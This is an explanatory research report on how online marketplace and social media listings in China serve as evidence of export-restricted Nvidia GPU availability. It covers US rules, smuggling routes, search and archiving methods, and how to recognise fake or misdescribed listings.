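# Online marketplace and social media listings as evidence of restricted GPU availability in China

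## Which chips are restricted and where they are offered for sale

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Vendors in China still offer these chips for sale through listings, which are public or semi-public offers in online shops, forum posts, short videos and chat groups. Nobody publishes a count of the restricted chips that have reached China, so journalists and researchers use listings as evidence of which chips are available there, in what quantity and at what price.

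*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave a best guess that hundreds of controlled chips, or at most a few thousand, would reach China that year. Its evidence included a video on Chinese social media of someone who seemed to have obtained four Nvidia H100s. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) later found 132 listings on three Chinese platforms. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), a film later published as text, a team of hardware reviewers from Gamers Nexus interviewed middlemen, repairers and users in Hong Kong and mainland China. The research group Epoch AI collects published allegations of diversion (the redirection of lawfully purchased chips to a prohibited destination), and its total reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of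 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Most of those allegations have yet to be proven in court.

### Chips, cards and servers

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip first designed to draw 3D scenes in video games. It does many calculations at once, which training or running a large AI system also requires. Demand surged after ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

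Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have names made up of a letter for the design generation and a number for the model. The A100 is the oldest covered here. The H100 and H200 came next, followed by the B200 and B300 of the Blackwell generation, and then the Rubin generation. The A800, H800 and H20 are weaker versions that Nvidia made for China to stay within the US limits at the time. In mid-2025 black-market buyers wanted the B200 most, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, which relays a Financial Times investigation.

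These chips are sold mainly as single cards or as eight-GPU servers. A card holds one GPU and plugs into a slot in a computer. An eight-GPU server is a complete machine with fast links between the GPUs so that they can work on one job together, and it is the usual unit of sale for data-centre chips. A post offering "ten H100" may therefore mean ten chips or eighty. Grunewald and Fist found 75 listings for cards and 57 for servers. They also found Chinese retailers advertising servers from Chinese makers such as Inspur that contained banned Nvidia chips. This suggests that loose cards or modules also cross the border and that some of the assembly happens in China.

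### The US rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. It mostly sets technical limits, and chips above them need a licence. A restricted GPU is one whose export to China needed a US licence on the date in question. The limits have changed several times, "in fits and starts" according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

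| Date | US measure | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips | A100 and H100 need a licence; A800 and H800 do not | Grunewald and Fist |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits | A800 and H800 need a licence too | Grunewald and Fist |
| April 2025 | H20 restriction | Exports of the H20 and of AMD's similar MI308 stop | Tom's Hardware |
| Summer 2025 | Reversal on the H20 | Washington agrees to license two models, for a 15% share | Gamers Nexus |
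| 2026 | H200 approvals | Approved Chinese firms may buy the H200; Washington takes 25% of sales | China Money Network |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Chips for data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence, as do most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | Morrison Foerster |

The date of a listing therefore matters as much as the model. An A800 on sale in the summer of 2023 was an ordinary import. If a vendor imported one a year later, someone in the supply chain must have broken or got around the US rules, unless the chip was old stock.

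As of early December 2026, the clearest cases of restricted chips are Blackwell and Rubin, which the United States still bars from China. The H200 needs a licence, but some buyers have one. The Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms by May, and in July a senior official told Congress that "very few" of the chips had shipped, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Since then, the presence of an H200 in mainland China has not been enough to indicate smuggling. The presence of an H20 isn't enough either, because Nvidia sold that chip there lawfully until April 2025.

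It is harder to tell whether gaming cards are restricted. Vendors advertise the RTX 5090, a consumer card, alongside complete B200 servers, and Tom's Hardware lists it among the goods on offer without giving its licence status. Nvidia made a weaker RTX 5090 D for China, which implies that it considered the full card over the limit at the time. Anyone counting 5090 listings should check the rule in force when each was posted, and should count them separately from data-centre chips, because 5090 listings are weak evidence about the supply of eight-GPU servers.

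The November 2026 rule covers who uses a chip as well as where it goes. BIS (2026) announced it as a way to stop buyers from evading the shipping controls by renting computing power in third countries. Within days, vendors floated deals for thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies, according to people who spoke to CNBC (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). A change in the law can therefore lead to a burst of offers without any more chips entering China.

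### From foreign purchaser to Chinese buyer

Nvidia does not sell the barred models to Chinese customers, so they are traded on a grey market, where genuine goods are sold outside the maker's authorised channels. Usually a shell company in East or Southeast Asia buys the chips and re-exports them, sometimes labelled as goods such as tea or toys. Grunewald and Fist retell a case reported by the news site The Information, in which a company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, an order worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian company with a website and an email address, and rented data-centre space to hold the GPUs in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The chips left for China some weeks later.

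Many shipments pass through Hong Kong and then over the border to Shenzhen. *倒卖B300* (财经杂志, 2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, follows several people who work on that last stretch. One of them, Zhang Yilin, visited three Hong Kong warehouses with a customer in September and counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and more than ten H200 servers. The customer had come for four AMD servers. To get them to Shenzhen, the group had to agree on who would pay the 13% import tax and then send dollars to the owner, which they couldn't do from their company's bank account. A mainland trading company that could both pay abroad and handle customs took over the deal and took a cut of the money, and Zhang earned nothing. Importers of this kind are part of the supply chain, but listings seldom name them.

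Inside China, owners of the goods (货主) tend to hide behind brokers (居间人), who arrange sales of goods that someone else holds. Owners have trouble telling real customers from rivals and onlookers, and they fear being reported, so each extra broker gives them more protection. Another of the magazine's subjects, Zhou Zijie, heard in August that the owner of some B300s was staying at a Shenzhen hotel. He found perhaps forty or fifty people waiting in the lobby and on the street, asked them one by one, and learned that they were all brokers. After nearly two months in the trade, he had not closed a sale. Many people who advertise a server may therefore not own one, and several may be advertising the same machine.

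Vendors also distinguish spot stock (现货), which they say is on hand, from forward orders (期货), which they promise to obtain after the buyer commits. One supplier told 财经杂志 that the wait for a forward B300 was about 8 to 12 weeks in August.

### Why vendors advertise openly

US law forbids exporting these chips to China without a license. But China did not prohibit their resale, at least in 2025, and anyone could trade them if they paid the proper taxes, according to Tom's Hardware's report on a Financial Times investigation. A Shenzhen shopkeeper with no American business has little to fear from the US Commerce Department and needs to advertise to attract customers. Gamers Nexus described the trade in China as "just a market", though several people it met answered one of its questions with an idiom about keeping one eye open and one eye closed, which sounds more like official tolerance than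 permission.

Nvidia's barred chips were still openly on sale in November 2026, when the Washington Post found them at Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's vast electronics market, according to the extract in Political Wire's *Top Nvidia Chips Are Still Being Sold in China* (2026). Ferreira (2026) writes in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that finding the chips there is a matter of asking the right person.

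Chinese policy on buying from Nvidia has meanwhile shifted, mostly towards control. By August 2025, China's internet regulator had called some American GPUs a security risk and asked whether they contained back doors. According to analysts in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), Beijing was ready in July 2026 to allow limited purchases of the H200 to temporarily ease a shortage of training capacity. It then issued import licences case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). According to Reuters, the United States had cleared some companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but Beijing wants them to keep most of these outside the mainland, with Hong Kong as a permitted destination.

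These steps concern imports and purchases by large companies. They do not ban reselling a server already in the country, but they make the 2025 description too simple for late 2026. 财经杂志 warned in October that people in the B300 trade run legal risks under Chinese as well as American law. Open advertising is good evidence that vendors expect no trouble, but weaker evidence that a particular machine entered China with the proper paperwork.

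### What an outsider can see on each channel

| Channel | Visible to an outsider | Evidence of restricted-GPU sales |
|---|---|---|
| Shops: Taobao, JD.com | Product page, shop name, photos, asking price | Systematic search by Grunewald and Fist |
| Second-hand sales: Xianyu | Photos, asking price, seller's profile | Thin |
| Forum: Baidu Tieba | Dated posts and replies, sometimes a claimed quantity | Systematic search by Grunewald and Fist |
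| Video and lifestyle apps: Douyin, Xiaohongshu | Footage, comments, the account's earlier posts | Press reports of open adverts |
| Closed groups: WeChat | Very little without an invitation | Brokers' accounts to reporters |
| Closed groups: Telegram | Public channels, but not private groups | Thin |

Taobao is China's largest online shopping platform, and JD.com is a rival with a heavy focus on electronics. Their pages are the easiest to search and the most standardised, but the forum Tieba was the only site where Grunewald and Fist sometimes found vendors stating how much stock they had on hand.

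Video is sometimes stronger evidence than text, but it can mislead even when it isn't faked. On the day Zhang lost the AMD deal, he still posted a video on Douyin that ended with a line announcing that the transaction was complete.

Outsiders cannot see much of the trade. Zhou flew to Shenzhen to be near the goods but spent most of his time there online, setting up chat groups, taking calls and sifting rumours. Large orders are the least likely to appear in public, because large buyers get better prices and more reliable delivery by negotiating directly with suppliers further up the chain. Searchable channels therefore probably over-represent small vendors and brokers.

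There is little evidence on whether restricted chips are offered on Xianyu or Telegram, and Grunewald and Fist searched neither. Xianyu is a plausible place to find used cards because it is a large second-hand marketplace. Telegram is a less plausible place for domestic sales because China blocks it, and a group there might serve traders abroad instead. Neither belongs in an estimate of Chinese supply until somebody documents actual offers.

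### The four claims in a listing

A vendor who lists an item on any channel claims that it is genuine, that the vendor has it, that it is in China, and that a buyer can get it at the stated price. Any one of these claims can be false even if the others are true.

Grunewald and Fist think it likely that at least some of the listings they found were fake or for counterfeit goods. 财经杂志 reports that before Zhou flew to Shenzhen, some people said the city had 1,000 B300s in spot stock, while others said it had only touts and swindlers. Servers offered by a Chinese reseller may also be outside China. Amir (2026), in *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*, reports that a reseller offered Russian buyers B300 servers that it described as ready to ship and that were supposedly in Malaysia.

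Zhou once visited a warehouse near the Hong Kong border where he could view a B300, but only without his phone. The owner would sell him that one machine only if he also signed forward orders for eight more.

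## Finding, recording and counting listings

The way researchers collect listings determines what a count of them means. The main published search is by Grunewald and Fist, and its data go up to December 2024.

### The CNAS search

Grunewald and Fist ran automated searches of Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao, then checked each result by hand and kept it if the vendor claimed to be selling an export-controlled chip. This left 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Many had photos, and the authors published a spreadsheet with an overview of those. Some Tieba vendors also said how much stock they had, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but the authors call these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

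The search covered only H100 and H200 products, the most popular data-centre products released after the export controls began. This makes the results easier to interpret, because Chinese companies could lawfully buy the A100, A800 and H800 before the limits tightened, so an advert for one of those chips need not indicate smuggling. An H100 on the mainland in December 2024 was much harder to explain innocently.

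The 132 listings cover only two chips, so the count leaves out gaming cards, older data-centre chips and the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia launched that same month. Anyone repeating the search now would have to change the list of chips, because some Chinese companies have since received licensed H200s. They would also have to report each model separately so that readers could compare the new count with the old one.

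Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a smuggling ecosystem exists and that smuggled chips are readily available in China's informal and second-hand markets. They describe the search as non-exhaustive and think it "highly unlikely to reflect the true extent" of smuggling, since it probably misses the larger sales and includes some fakes. These problems would weaken an estimate of quantity more than they weaken this conclusion. If half of the listings were false, the remaining 66 would still be plenty to show that a market exists. The listings are also only one of the paper's four lines of argument, and another, based on press investigations, doesn't depend on them.

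The paper gives the platforms, the GPU models and the date of the search, but not the search terms. Another researcher therefore couldn't repeat the search exactly, or tell whether a different result came from a change in the market or from different search terms.

### Choosing search terms

The closest thing to a standard for this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a guide from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR). It is meant for people who collect online evidence of war crimes and human rights abuses, so parts of it are stricter than a market survey needs, but its advice on searching applies well here. OHCHR recommends starting with a written research question and noting which starting points are facts and which are assumptions. It also advises investigators to use keywords in every relevant language and script, and to record the terms and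 search engines that led them to each useful item. They don't need to keep every search result.

For GPUs the obvious keyword is the model number, which is the same in Chinese and English. On its own it brings up a lot of junk. "H100" is also the name of a cooler for desktop computers, for example. Chinese trade words help to narrow the results:

| Chinese term | Meaning | Use in a search |
|---|---|---|
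| 八卡, 8卡 | Eight cards | Finds eight-GPU servers |
| 模组 | Module | Finds GPU assemblies sold without the rest of the server |
| 准系统 | Barebones system | Finds servers sold without some of their parts |
| 涡轮 | Turbo | Finds cards with blower coolers |
| 现货, 期货 | Spot stock, forward order | Separates goods said to be on hand from goods to be obtained later |
| 求购, 收 | Wanted | Filters out posts by buyers |
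| 租赁, 出租 | Rental | Filters out offers to rent computing power |

A blower cooler pushes hot air out of the back of the card, so several cards can be packed side by side in a server. Vendors often call such a card a "Turbo". In June 2025 TechPowerUp reported on photos from the second-hand site Xianyu, also known as Goofish, that showed a large stock of unbranded cards called "RTX 5090 32G D7 Turbo" ("D7" is short for GDDR7, the card's type of memory). An English-speaking researcher who searched for "RTX 5090 blower" could easily have missed them. Xianyu is therefore worth searching, at least for gaming cards.

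Server model numbers are useful search terms too. Grunewald and Fist cite a September 2024 page offering a server from the Chinese maker Inspur, with both the model number, NF5688A7, and "H100 8 GPU" in its title. A vendor seeking less attention could leave out "H100" and still reach buyers who knew the server. The page was on ICQQG, which wasn't one of the three platforms in Grunewald and Fist's count, so their total left out at least one offer they knew about.

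Vendors can also hide a model's name by putting a space in the middle of "H100", replacing the zeros with the letter O, or showing the model only in a photo. Boxes in the background of the Xianyu photos had stickers for the RTX 4090 and RTX 4070, which TechPowerUp thought might be a diversion tactic. OHCHR, writing about hate speech, warns that outsiders often miss coded language and advises investigators to consult people who know it. For GPU listings, those people could include brokers and repairers.

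The list of search terms will grow as the researcher finds new spellings, and each addition needs a date. If a June search uses ten terms and a September search uses fifteen, the count may rise even though the number of listings has stayed the same. The simplest solution is to keep running the original ten and report results from the other five separately.

### Searching each site and checking the hits

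Researchers have to search each platform separately, usually from a logged-in account. Shopping sites rank results partly by the user's location and past behaviour, so two people who run the same search may see different listings. Using a new account reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Running the same search from two accounts gives a rough idea of how many listings each one misses. Suppose the first account finds 80 relevant listings and the second finds 60, with 40 found by both. Together they have found 100 different listings. If the two searches are independent and every listing is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 80 × 60 ÷ 40 = 120, so about 20 are still missing. In practice, both accounts tend to be shown the same popular listings, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out offers in closed WeChat groups, which neither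 account could find.

Shopping sites generally forbid automated collection in their terms of use and enforce this with login pages, CAPTCHAs and account bans. For a researcher abroad, the main risk is losing the account partway through, which leaves an incomplete count with gaps that are hard to describe. Searching by hand for a short list of terms is slower but less likely to cause these problems.

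Someone then has to read each result. Wccftech's *After RTX 5090, RTX 5080, RTX 5070 Ti, And RTX 5060 Ti* describes cards on Taobao apparently converted to blower coolers. The cards covered almost the whole RTX 50 range, and Wccftech couldn't tell which model was in the photos. Most of that range is weaker than the RTX 5090, and some of it is sold normally in China. A program that counted every "RTX 50 Turbo" page as a restricted GPU would therefore include many lawful cards.

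The person checking should also note whether the offer is for a chip, a card or a server, whether the vendor says the goods are in China, and when the vendor posted the offer. Forum posts can stay online for years, so a post visible in 2026 may describe stock from 2023. Borderline cases are common, so it helps if two people classify the same sample separately and compare their answers.

Grunewald and Fist checked whether the vendor *claimed* to sell a controlled chip. This kind of check removes irrelevant pages but not convincing fakes.

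### Counting vendors and lots

Grunewald and Fist estimated that the 132 listings came from around 70 vendors, a number that matches an earlier newspaper count. They thought the true number of vendors could be half or double that. Some vendors may run several online shops or have nothing to sell, which would make 70 too high. But some vendors don't advertise online, especially those who sell large numbers of GPUs, and the search may have missed others.

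To group listings by vendor, a researcher can look for shared phone numbers, WeChat names, registered companies or photos. Shared photos may mean that one vendor has several shops, or that several brokers are advertising the same goods with the owner's photos. Contact details often help distinguish these cases, though a vendor can use more than one phone number.

Brokers advertising the same GPUs distort the count more than duplicate shops do. Suppose an owner has ten eight-GPU servers, and six brokers each advertise the whole lot, two of them in two shops each. A search will find eight listings from six vendors. The listed quantities add up to 640 GPUs, but there are only 80. Removing duplicate shops would reduce the total only to 480, because the six brokers are different people. This scenario is plausible, given the crowd of brokers at the Shenzhen hotel.

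The researcher should therefore report listings, vendors and probable lots as separate numbers. The number of lots will be the least certain. Brokers rarely name the owner and may change the description or quantity, so a researcher may count the same lot twice. A researcher may also count too few lots by merging the listings of two vendors who have identical servers from the same maker and use the same stock photo.

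### The JD.com listings of May 2026

In mid-May 2026, a user on X noticed restricted Nvidia cards for sale on JD.com. Zafar reports in *China's Largest Retailer, JD, Is Selling Banned NVIDIA RTX 5090* that an RTX 5090 with a blower cooler was listed at 35,999 yuan. Two versions of the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with three times as much memory, were listed at 91,999 yuan for the server version and 76,999 yuan for the desktop version. The listings soon disappeared.

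It was unclear who was selling the cards. TweakTown's *Popular Chinese retailer JD briefly listed banned RTX 5090* reported that the shop was called "AI Hardware JD Self-Operated Zone". On JD.com, "self-operated" (自营) normally means that JD itself is the seller, and some people at first took the listings as a sign that the cards now had official approval. The US government had just cleared about ten Chinese companies, including JD, to buy the H200, which made this more believable, but that clearance didn't cover these cards.

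Another X user, MEGAsizeGPU, said the shop belonged to a third-party seller with a history of offering unofficial products, including blower-style RTX 4090s after the export ban on that card. Despite its headline, Zafar's article also describes a third-party storefront. In *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2*, a later article for the same site, Mujtaba again wrote that JD had been selling the cards. He also included the RTX 5090 D v2, which the earlier articles describe as a version made for lawful sale in China.

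The third-party explanation is more likely because it fits the shop's history, but that history comes from a single X user. A saved copy of the shop's business licence could have settled the question by naming the company behind it. The seller's identity matters because one of China's largest retailers selling banned cards under its own name would suggest it was very confident that nobody would object, while a small reseller using a misleading shop name would only add one more vendor to an already known market. Either way, the listings don't show that a buyer received a card.

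The disappearance is also hard to interpret. MEGAsizeGPU said the listings came down after people began discussing them on X, and Mujtaba links the removal to media coverage, so publicity seems a better explanation than the shop running out of stock. A researcher who finds a page like this should save it before telling anyone about it.

### Saving a listing so that others can check it

A cropped screenshot of a price is weak evidence because it is easy to edit and leaves out most of what a reader would want to check. A full-page capture includes the web address, the shop's name, the description and any comments. The researcher should also save the page's underlying code and the original photos or videos, which may contain details that the screenshot loses. The shop's profile and licence are often on separate pages and need their own captures.

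Each capture needs a time stamp with the time zone and a hash, which is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing even one pixel of an image produces a different hash, so anyone can recalculate the hash later to check that the file is still the same. But the hash can't prove that the researcher captured the page honestly, and it can't prove the date unless the researcher gave someone else a copy of the hash at the time.

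It is useful to have an independent archive fetch its own copy of a listing page. This works for many public pages, but not for a WeChat group or a shop page that requires a login, where the archive may save only the login screen. A continuous screen recording that starts from the search box is a reasonable substitute, though readers must still trust the person who made it.

The archive has to be trustworthy too. Grunewald and Fist's reference for the Inspur server links to a copy on archive.ph, one of archive.today's addresses. In February 2026, Wikipedia editors found that archive.today's operator had altered some saved pages during a dispute with a blogger, replacing one of the operator's own aliases with the blogger's name (Mitchsavl, 2026, *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*). The site also ran a script that used visitors' browsers to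 attack the blog.

English Wikipedia decided to remove its almost 700,000 links to the service. One editor objected that there was only one known case of tampering, and others worried about losing pages that survive nowhere else. There is no sign that anyone altered the Inspur page, but a researcher can't rule it out from that copy alone, and an operator who has changed one page could change another. Saving each listing with two unrelated archives and keeping a private copy with its hash would make such tampering much easier to detect. OHCHR similarly advises people who use free tools to find out who made them, check whether anyone has audited them, and have a backup.

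The files also need a record of who collected them, who has handled them since and whether anyone has deleted anything. Courts may give evidence less weight if this record, called the chain of custody, has gaps. OHCHR also advises investigators to look for evidence that could clear a suspect. In a GPU search, that might be a vendor's statement that a card entered China before the rules changed, which the researcher should save along with the advert.

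Even a perfect capture of a listing proves only that somebody made the offer. OHCHR makes the same distinction for a video of a person speaking. An investigator has to authenticate the video and then separately verify what the person says.

### Repeating the search

A single search finds only the listings that are online that day. It tends to over-represent listings that stay up for a long time, including old adverts that vendors forgot to remove, and it misses most of those that last only a few days. A monthly search could easily have missed the JD.com listings.

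Researchers who repeat the search on fixed dates, with the same terms and accounts, can see which listings are new, changed or gone. OHCHR calls this monitoring and recommends keeping a list of the sites and accounts to watch, with the reason for watching each one, the person responsible and how often they check. If software does the checking, the researcher should record its name and version, because an update could change the results.

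Fixed dates also stop researchers from searching only when there is news. A burst of offers after a change in US law would look like a lasting increase if nobody had searched the month before. Between these dates, a researcher can check a few important shops more often, but should leave the extra finds out of the regular count. A missing page should be recorded as "no longer visible" rather than "sold", since the vendor may have deleted it, the platform removed it, or the search engine stopped showing it.

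### Risks to researchers and sources

Researchers who only read public pages from abroad face fairly modest risks, but these increase once vendors know about the research. According to a summary by AFCEA, an American defence-technology association, the Berkeley Protocol warns that the targets of an investigation may retaliate with phishing or by manipulating the investigators. A file sent as a "stock list" could contain malware, so researchers should open such files on a separate computer. They should also keep their research accounts separate from their personal ones.

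Grunewald and Fist warn that collecting data on the ground in China, especially with the help of Chinese citizens, risks retribution from the country's security authorities. They contrast this with research on the chips in Russian weapons, where Ukrainian soldiers could collect the hardware for analysts to study. Nobody in China has a similar incentive to uncover smuggled GPUs. This is one reason researchers rely so much on listings, which they can read without help from anyone in the country.

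Chinese policy can add to a source's risk. In spring 2026 Beijing was telling the country's largest AI companies to stop acquiring Nvidia processors, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*. An employee who confirmed that new Nvidia servers had arrived might therefore have gotten the company in trouble with both the Chinese and US governments. Beijing has since allowed some H200 purchases, but a source can't know which policy will apply when the research is published.

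Publishing the raw data makes a count easier to check but can expose people. A vendor's phone number may belong to a junior broker, and a photo may show a face or a recognisable warehouse. OHCHR recommends deciding whether an item is relevant before collecting it, partly to protect privacy, and setting rules for who may see sensitive data. A public spreadsheet could give each vendor a code and leave out contact details, while the full captures stay in a restricted archive that other researchers can ask to inspect.

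Restricting access to the files may not protect a source if the material ends up in a criminal case. Prosecutors often have to share relevant evidence with the defence, and a court may not agree to keep the source's identity secret. A researcher can't promise anonymity to someone whose name is in the files, so it is safer not to record the name unless the research requires it.

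## Fake, scam and misdescribed listings

Some false listings are frauds. Others are posted by brokers who hope to find the goods later, or include a made-up price because the shop page requires one. How a researcher should treat a false listing depends on which of its claims is false. Listings for counterfeit H100s should be excluded from the count. A broker's advert for someone else's server still refers to a real machine. A made-up price distorts the price data but doesn't affect the count.

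| Claim that fails | Type of listing | What the vendor gains | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item is genuine | Cheap or dead chip relabelled as a better one | The price difference | Chip size, date code or surrounding parts don't match the model |
| The item is genuine | Card without its processor | A second sale, after selling the chip | Vendor won't show the card running |
| The item is genuine | Broken or worn-out card described as working | The price of a good card | No test results, no returns |
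| The item is genuine | Card rebuilt with extra memory but described as a factory product | A higher price from AI users | A memory size that Nvidia never sold on that model |
| The vendor has it | Deposit fraud | The deposit | Payment before inspection, to an unrelated account |
| The vendor has it | Broker's advert for goods not yet found | Customers and a possible commission | Every model on offer, no details of any one machine |
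| The vendor has it | Forward order presented as spot stock | Use of the buyer's money to obtain the goods | A delivery date that keeps moving |
| It is in China | Stock in another country or in Hong Kong | Mainland customers, who must handle the import | Price in dollars or without import tax |
| The buyer can get it at that price | Bait price | A private chat with the buyer, or the buyer's money | Price far below other offers, then a move to another site |
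| The buyer can get it at that price | Placeholder price | Secrecy from rivals | 1 yuan, or a row of nines |

None of these signs proves fraud. Honest vendors ask for deposits too, and a cautious owner may hide the details of a real machine.

### Fake and gutted gaming cards

Most of the well-documented fakes are gaming cards. Buyers take dead cards to repairers, and some repairers film what they find inside. Three of the Chinese cases come from one repairer, known as Brother Zhang.

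In June 2025 a customer sent a repair technician four faulty RTX 4090s, bought from an overseas seller for 10,000 yuan each. Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends four RTX 4090s to a repair technician* reports that three were fakes with chips from the older RTX 3080 or 3090. TechSpot's *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes* notes that one clue was the position of the QR code on the chip, which few buyers would know to check.

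The second case, in January 2026, involved a discounted card sold as a Gigabyte RTX 4080. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM shortage fuels fake GPU scams* reported that the card contained a laptop version of the much weaker RTX 3060, along with fake memory. King of Computer Media's *Failed Challenge to Spot the Flaw!* (2026) identifies the platform as Xianyu.

The third, in June 2026, was a supposedly broken RTX 4090 that cost about $222. Repairers gamble on such cards, hoping to fix and resell them. The GPU chip carried the right model code, but its date code implied it was made in 2030, and it had no QR code. It also felt too smooth and turned out to be a piece of plastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*. The memory chips were scrap put there to fill the board.

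Other repairers have found similar fakes. In April 2025 UNIKO's Hardware described a fake ASUS RTX 4080 Super that a repairer had shown on the video site Bilibili. Forgers grind the surface off an old chip and print a new model code on it, but they leave the tiny capacitors around the chip in place. The repairer compared their pattern with those of known chips and found that it exactly matched a laptop RTX 3060. Wccftech reported that a buyer paid 3,800 yuan for a supposed RTX 4090 whose packaging and warranty labels were in order but whose chip was much too small for that model.

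Some cards have no processor. Tom's Hardware's *Hong Kong RTX 4090 buyer shocked as purchase lacked GPU and VRAM* relays the account of a buyer who found an MSI RTX 4090 on the second-hand site Carousell and paid the seller HK$13,000 in person. He complained that the local police showed little interest. In Germany in 2026, one seller took €4,050 from two buyers for hollow RTX 5090s. One of the buyers had insisted on meeting face to face but had no computer with him to test the card, according to 凤凰网's *RTX 5090现空芯骗局！玩家花1.4万买到显卡壳* (2026).

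The trade in rebuilt cards is a likely source of these shells. Gamers Nexus met Chinese repairers who salvage chips from dead boards and build cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. Nvidia's partners shipped the RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory, so one with 48 GB has been rebuilt. It contains a genuine restricted GPU and may work perfectly well, so researchers should count it and note the alteration. But if the chip came from a working card, the leftover board and cooler still look like an RTX 4090 from the outside. Tom's Hardware reports that stripped cards like these reach online marketplaces. One chip can therefore lead to two listings, only one of which offers a GPU.

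Sources disagree about whether a test would catch a relabelled chip. Tom's Hardware warns that running a benchmark isn't enough, because forgers have put RTX 3080 and 3090 chips into cards sold as RTX 4090s. UNIKO's Hardware says such a card couldn't run at all, because the two generations need different circuits on the board. The three fakes from June 2025 apparently couldn't run, which supports UNIKO's view. A live test of the card would probably have exposed every fake described here. A photo of the chip is much weaker protection. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* describes a case that began on eBay, in which forgers had shaved the markings off both the processor and the memory and laser-etched new ones.

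Only some of these cases involve restricted GPUs. The RTX 4090 and 5090 exceed the US export limit, while the RTX 4080 is a weaker card that Nvidia could sell in China. Fakes of restricted and unrestricted cards involve the same techniques, so cases involving the weaker cards still help in recognizing a fake.

"Fake" can also loosely describe cards from brands that have no licence from Nvidia, as it does in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Ramps Up Battle Against Makers of Unlicensed GeForce Cards*. These cards may contain real Nvidia chips, so a researcher who reads that a platform has removed "fake" cards should check which kind it removed.

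### Data-centre hardware

There are far fewer published teardowns of fake data-centre hardware, but this doesn't show that such fakes are rare. A company that loses money on a fake server has less reason to publicise it than a repairer with a video channel, especially if the purchase might interest the US government. But large buyers are also better able to test a server before paying, for example by asking to see all eight GPUs running, which makes it harder to sell them a plastic chip.

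Worn-out hardware may be a more common problem than fakes. Data-centre GPUs typically last two to five years, and Notebookcheck reports that failures are rising among the H100s and A100s in China. One repair company set up a separate subsidiary for AI GPUs in late 2024. A vendor can sell a genuine but refurbished H100 with a history of faults as if it were new. After the cryptocurrency boom, vendors did this with gaming cards that had been used for mining, which they cleaned and repackaged.

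The best-documented dispute over data-centre chips is about goods that didn't arrive. In December 2023, a subsidiary of Super Telecom (超讯通信), a listed company based in Guangzhou, agreed to sell Nvidia H800 modules to a data company in Jining for 472 million yuan. The United States had begun requiring a licence for the H800 about two months earlier. The customer paid 236 million yuan in advance. By January 2026, it had received goods covering only 61.6 million yuan of this and was suing for the rest and a penalty, according to 超讯通信's notice to investors, *关于公司及全资子公司涉及诉讼的公告* (2026).

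AsianFin's *Super Telecom Faces Major Legal Battles Amid Computing Power Transition* blames a supplier further up the chain, which took a prepayment and failed to deliver. (The amounts in that article are ten times too high.) The server company Inspur Software had already sued over the same deal. 超讯通信's *关于诉讼事项进展暨收到《民事调解书》的公告* (2024) records that this case ended in mediation, with Inspur Software accepting that Super Telecom bore no liability in it. None of this amounts to a finding of fraud, but it shows how a vendor can sign a contract, deliver some real chips and still be unable to supply most of the order. An advert for the whole quantity would have been poor evidence of stock, though not simply a lie.

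Super Telecom also turned out to be closer to a broker than its accounts implied. It recorded the full value of its custom server sales as revenue, but its suppliers shipped the servers directly to customers. China's securities regulator therefore classed it as an agent in those sales, in a decision that 超讯通信 (2025) published. A forum post can certainly give the wrong impression about who is supplying a server if a listed company's annual report can.

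### Goods the vendor does not have

In deposit fraud, the vendor invents stock, takes money to reserve it, and then disappears or keeps making excuses. The paperwork can be convincing. In a Taiwanese criminal case, the general manager of a small technology company told a buyer in February 2021 that his company had ordered at least 5,000 RTX 3090s from a distributor of Gigabyte cards. He backed this up with a purchase-intent contract between the two companies. The buyer agreed to take 2,000 cards and transferred NT$31.2 million, then worth about $1.1 million. When the cards didn't arrive, the manager produced bank transfer forms that contained a deliberate mistake. The court sentenced him to one year and ten months in prison, according to 臺灣臺北地方法院's judgment, *刑事判決 112年度易字第540號*.

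This happened outside mainland China and before the US chip controls, so it isn't evidence of how common the fraud is among vendors of restricted GPUs. But the same trick would work with an H100. A contract to buy goods shows, at best, that someone hoped to have them, and an investigator should treat it as a lead to the supplier.

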